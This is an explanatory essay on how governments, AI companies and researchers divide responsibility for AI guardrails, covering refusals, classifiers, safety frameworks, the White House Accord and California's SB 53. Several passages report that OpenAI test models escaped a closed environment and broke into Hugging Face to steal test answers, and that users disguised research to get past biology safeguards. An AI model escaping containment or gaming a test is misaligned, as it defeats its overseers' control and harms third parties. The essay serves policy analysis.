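# How regulators, companies and researchers divide responsibility for AI guardrails and their enforcement

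## What guardrails are and what it means to be responsible for one

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. The word covers a chatbot's refusal to answer, a filter that screens requests, a company's decision to postpone a release, and a law backed by fines. Governments, AI companies and researchers all contribute to the guardrails on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but they disagree about how to divide the work. Some people would leave most of it to the companies, which know the technology best. Others want governments to be able to block a model. Many existing arrangements fall between these positions, with companies writing their own rules and someone else checking them.

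People arguing about who is "responsible for AI safety" often misunderstand each other from the start because they have different guardrails or different kinds of responsibility in mind.

### Four levels of guardrail

A guardrail can be part of the model, the product built around it, the company's procedures or the law. Keeping an AI system from helping someone make a biological weapon involves all four.

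At the level of the model, the developer (the company that trains it) teaches it to refuse certain requests. This training produces a tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee refusal, and developers describe the results in relative terms. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, including some written by testers trying to make the model respond unsafely, while refusing fewer harmless ones. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) describe the underlying difficulty in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, writing that it is hard to design biosecurity guardrails without knowing how some AI systems will act.

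The product is everything the developer adds around the model before customers use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers alongside its Fable 5 model, which are smaller AI systems that look for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. The product also includes limits on access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Life scientists who want the advanced capabilities of the later Mythos 5.2 can apply through Anthropic's verification programme.

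Monitoring, also part of the product, catches some of the misuse that gets through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that scientists had got around the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. One of them had asked for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Scientists write grant applications routinely, so a single request like this may reveal very little. Anthropic banned the accounts but named no scientists, institutions or countries, partly because it was unsure of the scientists' intentions.

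Outsiders can sometimes tell a refusal by the model from a block by the product. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, does so with BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written biology prompts that range from benign to catastrophic. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one. The refusals shifted from the model's own replies to blocks by a separate filter. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. A company can loosen or tighten this sort of guardrail in days without changing the model's name.

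A company's procedures determine how strict its other measures have to be. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and concluded that it should treat the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and it chose the model's protections accordingly. Such tests usually follow a safety framework, the company's published document on dangerous capabilities. The company then decides whether to release the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. In August it narrowed the filter and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. In both cases the company judged for itself whether waiting was necessary, although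 it stood to lose by waiting.

Law can impose duties at any of these levels, and also on firms outside AI, such as those that sell synthetic DNA. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on the most capable models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used stop authority, the power to block a model, when it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as ERP Today reported in *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) argues in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the biology cases voluntarily, with no legal guardrails behind it, and she finds gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. Even if she is right about the blocking, her view that the law does far too little is too sweeping, given the EU and US measures.

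### Who knows what, and who controls what

A deployer, an organisation that puts someone else's model to use, usually sits between the developer and the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how knowledge is lost along this chain, leaving no one with a full view of the system. Users understand best what they want the system for, and therefore what would happen if it failed, but they may know nothing of weaknesses introduced earlier in the chain. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), this was less of a problem with older, single-purpose systems, because developer and deployer often built them together and could both foresee the likely harms.

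| Actor | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, internal tests, use of its own service | The model, its filters, the release date |
| Deployer | Its customers and the purpose of its product | Settings, added filters, who gets an account |
| Legislature | Evidence from hearings, voters' concerns | The text of duties and penalties |
| Regulator | What companies report or must hand over | Guidance, investigations and, where statute allows, fines |
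| Standards body | The technical practice its members bring | The wording of standards, with no power to punish |
| Outside evaluator | Its own test results, within the access it has | Its methods and findings |
| Academic researcher | Research methods, behaviour that outsiders can observe | Which questions to study and publish |
| Employee | Unpublished results and internal disagreements | Their own work, and whether to raise an alarm |
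| Court | The evidence the parties bring, usually after harm | Compensation and binding orders |

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven stages in the chain, from chip designers to end users, and point out a trade-off in choosing where to intervene. A rule aimed far upstream may restrict vaccine researchers along with attackers, since the same capability can help both. Targeting harmful uses downstream avoids this problem but requires someone to monitor how the technology is used.

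These parties also have different interests. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of discussions among industry, government and academia in Singapore, describes developers who want to protect trade secrets and limit their liability, and deployers who need more information from those developers.

### Four senses of responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes several overlapping meanings of "responsible". Four of them matter for guardrails. A person can have the task of running a guardrail. A person can have to explain what happened. A person or company can be liable, meaning that the law makes them pay for harm. Someone can also have the power to prevent the harm, whatever their job title or contract says.

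The political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability, or having to explain oneself, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a parliamentary committee or in some settings a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face sanctions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) conclude from this in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that the accountable party need not be the one who caused the harm. It may be a corporate officer, chosen for their rank or their ability to give an explanation.

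Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about loans, and assigns a compliance officer to check the answers. After a run of bad advice, the bank's executives have to explain it to the financial supervisor. The bank compensates the customers, though its contract may let it recover the money from the developer. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate special terms with developers because the banks are directly liable for failures and bias in AI systems. A contract can make the developer pay for a failure, but it doesn't enable the bank to retrain the model, which only the developer can do.

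Problems arise when someone is given a duty without the means to carry it out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds this risk in the EU's AI Act as applied to agents, AI systems that perform tasks on their own. The Act assigns duties by role, but downstream companies may lack the technical access to monitor or override an agent. Roles can also change, since under Article 25 a deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider, the Act's word for developer.

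Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, has a principle that matches liability to power. It holds the "least-cost avoider" liable, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest, so the principle often helps frame the question of who is liable without settling it.

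### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each contribution may look too small to deserve blame. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have done differently, and rejected the two usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

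In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument that companies spread development decisions over many people, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware adds its own faults. Machine learning adds another layer because developers build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many hands. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts that engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed for research published in 2023 tended to accept responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. The "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, is a separate worry. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains it as a lack of control. When a machine acts in ways its maker could not foresee, there may be no one to blame, even if it had only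 one maker.

An invented case shows how many parties can be involved in a biology guardrail. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous questions, and the model passes an outside evaluator's test of several hundred prompts. A software firm licenses the model for a laboratory assistant and gives verified scientists a more permissive setting, as its contract allows. A university confirms that each user is on its staff. Over four months, one of those users hides their purpose, asks two hundred questions that look like routine research, and then releases a dangerous pathogen. By then, the developer's reviewer has seen two flagged requests and cleared both, following the manual.

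The user is to blame for the attack, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the guardrail. Everyone else did their job, and each can say that their own part was small, that the user would have found another product, and that they never saw the two hundred questions together.

Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) offers replies to all of this. The excuse that someone else would have done it fails because it would clear every party in turn. Ignorance excuses only those who had no reason to expect this kind of failure. The parties here did have reason, since Anthropic warns in its own account of its biology safeguards that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Thompson also advises describing the outcome more narrowly. Nobody in the case caused "the outbreak" alone, but "no one reviewed the requests as a series" is a specific failure, and it is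 possible to find the people who could have created that job and did not. The search should start with the developer if it held the record of requests.

Thompson concedes that the faults of all the individuals may add up to less than the damage. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and trace them mainly to faulty method. The dispute matters less for guardrails than it might seem, because Thompson's remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. An organisation names particular people to oversee its structure and correct it, and if they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but more of one tends to mean less of the other.

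European law has moved some way in this direction. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and the revised Product Liability Directive widens the set of businesses that injured people can hold liable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of following an action along the chain in this way but objects that the rules stop at the model and do not trace its judgement back to the many people who shaped it. Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful about such tracing, which they regard as a solvable technical challenge.

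### From a principle to an enforced rule

Almost nobody disputes that AI should not help anyone build a biological weapon. Turning that principle into a rule that somebody enforces takes four steps.

1. A duty. The rule names who must do what, for example that a developer must keep its public models from giving such help.
2. A measurable test. Someone has to be able to tell compliance from failure, for instance by the share of hazardous prompts a model refuses.
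3. Someone who checks. That body needs legal authority, technical skill, money and access.
4. A consequence. Failure has to cost enough, and bring that cost often enough, to change behaviour.

The last three steps follow questions that Curl and Rozenshtein ask about any proposed law: whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the law, and whether the penalty deters violations. They draw on research on crime, which finds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They suggest that, for AI, spending money on detection may deter violations more than raising fines.

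Companies can take the early steps alone. In 2025, Anthropic turned its general standard, that safeguards be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, into a requirement to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to act against them. SecureBio, an outside organization, supplies part of the third step with a public test, but it cannot compel developers to do anything. A bad score may embarrass a developer but carries no legal penalty by itself.

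Even the measurable test is hard to write into law. If a law required models to refuse 85% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, xAI's Grok 4.7 would have passed in early October 2026, when it scored 88.5%, and failed a month later, when it scored about 80%. To make the rule binding, a legislature would have to specify how often to test models and what happens to a model already in use when its score drops.

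## Company promises and published safety frameworks

A company can set out a duty and a way of measuring it without waiting for a legislature to do so. It does this through a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires it to make or keep. Some of these promises run to dozens of pages and look much like regulations, but four questions help tell them apart.

1. Who may change it? A company can rewrite its own promise, whereas a driver cannot rewrite the speed limit.
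2. Can anyone outside the company observe a breach?
3. Who judges whether a breach has happened?
4. What follows? Breaking a rule leads to a penalty or an order. Breaking a promise usually leads to bad publicity, although a consumer-protection agency may treat some false promises as deception.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company test models before release, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

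At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, saying which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time, but each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had reached them. The governments at Seoul appointed no one to review those decisions.

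### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is mostly a list of conditional promises. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will take a certain precaution before going further. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023.

1. The company sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In the version of February 2026, a model would reach it by helping to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
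2. It tests the model. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by letting it reason step by step or by taking the best of several attempts. If they don't, a dangerous model can appear to fall below the threshold.
3. It applies the safeguards that the threshold calls for. In 2024 Anthropic planned to guard against help with weapons by combining access limits, filters and monitoring with a procedure for fixing newly discovered ways around the filters.
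4. It decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop training.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in its original policy, Anthropic promised to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Testing has become the weak step in these frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It chose to write a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it also means that the threshold no longer worked as a clear trigger, even for the people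 who wrote it.

A different problem with OpenAI's framework is that nobody outside the company can say authoritatively whether it has crossed a threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had reached the threshold, but it shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

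### How Anthropic changed its own promises

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the lapses it found. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapses, since outsiders would have struggled to discover a three-day delay. But it also judged for itself that they had posed minimal risk, and it relaxed its own requirement by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

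Small amendments can matter too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 removed Anthropic's promise to pause. Semafor reports that the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, and that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) first makes recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out what Anthropic itself will publish: a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports covering all its deployed models, with provision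 for outside review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, the power to approve its choice of reviewers.

Outsiders can therefore see more of what Anthropic does than before, but what they see has fewer consequences. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard safety promises by any AI company as worthless. The best defence of Anthropic is that it would not have kept the original promise under pressure, so replacing it openly was more honest than continuing to give people false assurance. That is a fair point about candour, but it implies that the original promise could not bind the company in the way people thought it did. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company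 can do without a policy.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not yet observed that much acceleration from its current models. The company's 2023 policy would have required it to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards, but its 2026 policy lets the company decide how to respond.

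### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord describes four layers of control and leaves most of the details open.

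| Layer | What companies should do | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | How much capability is too much, and what to do on finding it |
| Internal checking | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | How separate this team must be from the people it checks |
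| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they may see, whether they publish |
| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure problems are fixed | Whether the committee can stop a release |

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

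David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". There is a reasonable case for Sacks's view. Six fierce competitors accepted the same basic structure without waiting for Congress, and that structure puts safety in front of each company's directors. The promises have also become more concrete, with deadlines that anyone will be able to see the companies meet or miss. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

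Critics doubt that the structure will be very effective. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary that called morality perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's provisions for independent assessment and asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord leaves her question unanswered.

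The accord may also not change anyone's behaviour. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. For example, OpenAI already had a mechanism to isolate its test models from the web, but the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got around it. A company that already has controls can easily promise to have them, but it would be harder to commit to a standard for how well they must work.

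### Scoring companies against their promises

These arrangements give no one the job of judging whether companies keep their promises, so several groups of researchers have tried to do it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments of 2023 and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

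Companies earn points under the rubric only for what they disclose, and they have reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check. The study's main recommendation is that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are meeting each commitment.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included a lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development. If nobody can yet put a credible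 number on such risks, as some companies would say, it is hard to see how a company could know that a risk is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*. The institute gathers evidence on dozens of indicators, from published frameworks to whistleblower policies, and asks a panel of outside experts to grade each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI led the eight companies with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Because the institute wants slower AI development and the grades rest on expert judgement, the ranking of companies is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. All three assessments predate the accord and Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge.

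### The case for self-regulation

On the day of the industry accord, the vice president said the Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The argument for leaving guardrails to the companies has three premises, each partly right.

Companies know the most about their own models, and a regulator without this knowledge could easily ban something harmless or miss something dangerous. But companies don't always understand the information they have or act on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Hugging Face had by then caught the intruders itself, and according to Nolan it did so days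 before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Companies' knowledge of their models is a reason to let them help design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them judge the results.

Companies also move faster than governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and few legislatures could amend a law that often. But a company can loosen a safeguard as quickly as it can tighten one, and Anthropic used the same freedom to drop its pause pledge. Speed is most valuable for technical details, such as which prompts a filter should catch. People outside the company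 may prefer a basic promise that is slow to change.

The remaining premise is that companies suffer from their own failures and so have every reason to avoid them. A developer whose model does something terrible may lose customers, staff and investors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such pressures can also reward good conduct. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top".

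This mechanism is plausible, although the evidence for it comes from a chief executive describing his own company's success. It also works only for harms that the company pays for. The victim of the OpenAI break-in, for example, was Hugging Face. Two months later, on the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the failure had not made it an outcast. The premise fails for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people it harms. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu.

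### Whether one company can slow down alone

The leaders of these companies have themselves described a guardrail that self-regulation cannot provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong together. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be capable of taking over the entire internet.

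Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A single company can carry out only the first part alone. Amodei noted that some coordination is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

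Amodei's rivals were unusually supportive. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". They also report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

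The reasoning behind this is a collective action problem. A company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier, and its pause does not make the world safer, because someone else builds the model anyway. Each company therefore keeps going, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only its own work.

Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down alone, at least to some extent. On November 30 it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself. The gap gives a rough idea of how cautious a leading company thinks it can be when its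 rivals have promised nothing similar.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but asks why the people running it should set its speed. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A general slowdown would tend to protect its lead, which is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, though not a reason to think the limits are wrong. Amodei has asked for legislation, but there seems to be little support for it so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

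On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's central charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

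In his second essay, Amodei answers that a careful company at the front can raise the others' standards, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The statement can be reconciled with the *AI Safety Index*, because Anthropic can be joint first among eight companies and still be unsafe if all eight are.

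Public criticism of this kind is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, and it is hard to tell whether it hurt Anthropic. The company's shares fell below their offer price of $83 in the week after the statement and stood near $99 on the day it announced its delays, but share prices move for many reasons. The criticism may also discourage rivals from making explicit promises in their own frameworks, because Anthropic drew part of it by giving up an unusually explicit one.

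## Laws that hold companies to safety plans they write themselves

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mostly risks bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can take a developer to court for not following its framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and these also have companies write their own frameworks.

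### Three ways to write a safety rule

A legislature that wants to keep AI from helping with biological weapons can prescribe a measure, such as a filter on biology questions. It can instead prescribe a result, such as a limit on the share of hazardous prompts that a model answers, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

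In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called mandatory planning "management-based regulation" and set out when it and two other kinds of rule should work. Rules that prescribe a measure suit an industry whose firms are much alike, because one measure will fit them all. Rules that prescribe a result suit problems where the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost. Mandatory plans suit cases where firms differ and the regulator can't measure the result at reasonable cost. In food safety, for example, regulators require each processor to work out where contamination could enter its production line and to monitor those points.

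Frontier AI seems to be such a case. Models differ from one another and change every few months, and nobody can measure the most important result, the absence of a rare catastrophe, in an ordinary year. Some evidence suggests that mandatory planning can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories under state pollution-planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, at least in the first six years. But those factories also had to report their releases publicly, so anyone could see whether the plans were working, while AI companies have no comparable number to report.

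In a closely related idea, enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own safety rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. In the version Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a regulator first reads the rules and sends them back if they are too weak. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the arrangement would suit large firms with capable compliance departments, and that firms would be more committed to rules they had written themselves. They also foresaw that some firms would write rules that helped them evade the purpose of the law. The regulator's approval is the main protection against this, and the three American states have left it out.

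### From a veto to "trust but verify"

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, regardless of their own safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and did not properly reflect risk. Newsom then convened a working group to devise a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

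The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If a government regulates a fast-changing technology early, it may lock in policies that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose what they know partly resolves this dilemma. The government trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but it checks their claims. It can then use what it learns to develop stricter rules.

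This is a good argument for a first law, although it depends on the evidence reaching someone who can use it. Singer and colleagues also have ties to their subject. One has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives the companies' filings.

Lawmakers removed some of the means of verification in the new bill, SB 53, before passing it. One draft required annual outside audits of developers from 2030, a date the Assembly committee chose to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not. According to the legislature's analysis of late amendments, lawmakers also made confidential companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, which an earlier version would have made public. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

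### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later training as well as the original run. A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10²⁵ is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties. The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

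The revenue test exempts small firms, but it can also exempt dangerous ones. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and trained one of the world's most capable models would not have to write a framework if it sold almost nothing. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

The law also covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.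 The law does not cover, for example, a bank's chatbot that gives thousands of customers bad advice about loans.

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. Several concern the model: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, how the company reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and the risks of that in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Others concern the organisation, such as how it protects unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents and ensures that staff follow the framework. The company must also describe how it uses outside assessors, draws on published standards and decides when to update the document.

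The word "approaches" gives companies wide discretion. The law requires a company to have thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them. A company must explain how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but it could arguably comply by saying that it rarely uses any.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. SB 53 would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, even if that promise had been part of a framework under the law. Anthropic would have had to explain the change publicly, which it did without being required to.

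When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

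A large developer breaks the law if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send in a required document that meets the law's terms
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its framework
- fails to report a serious safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

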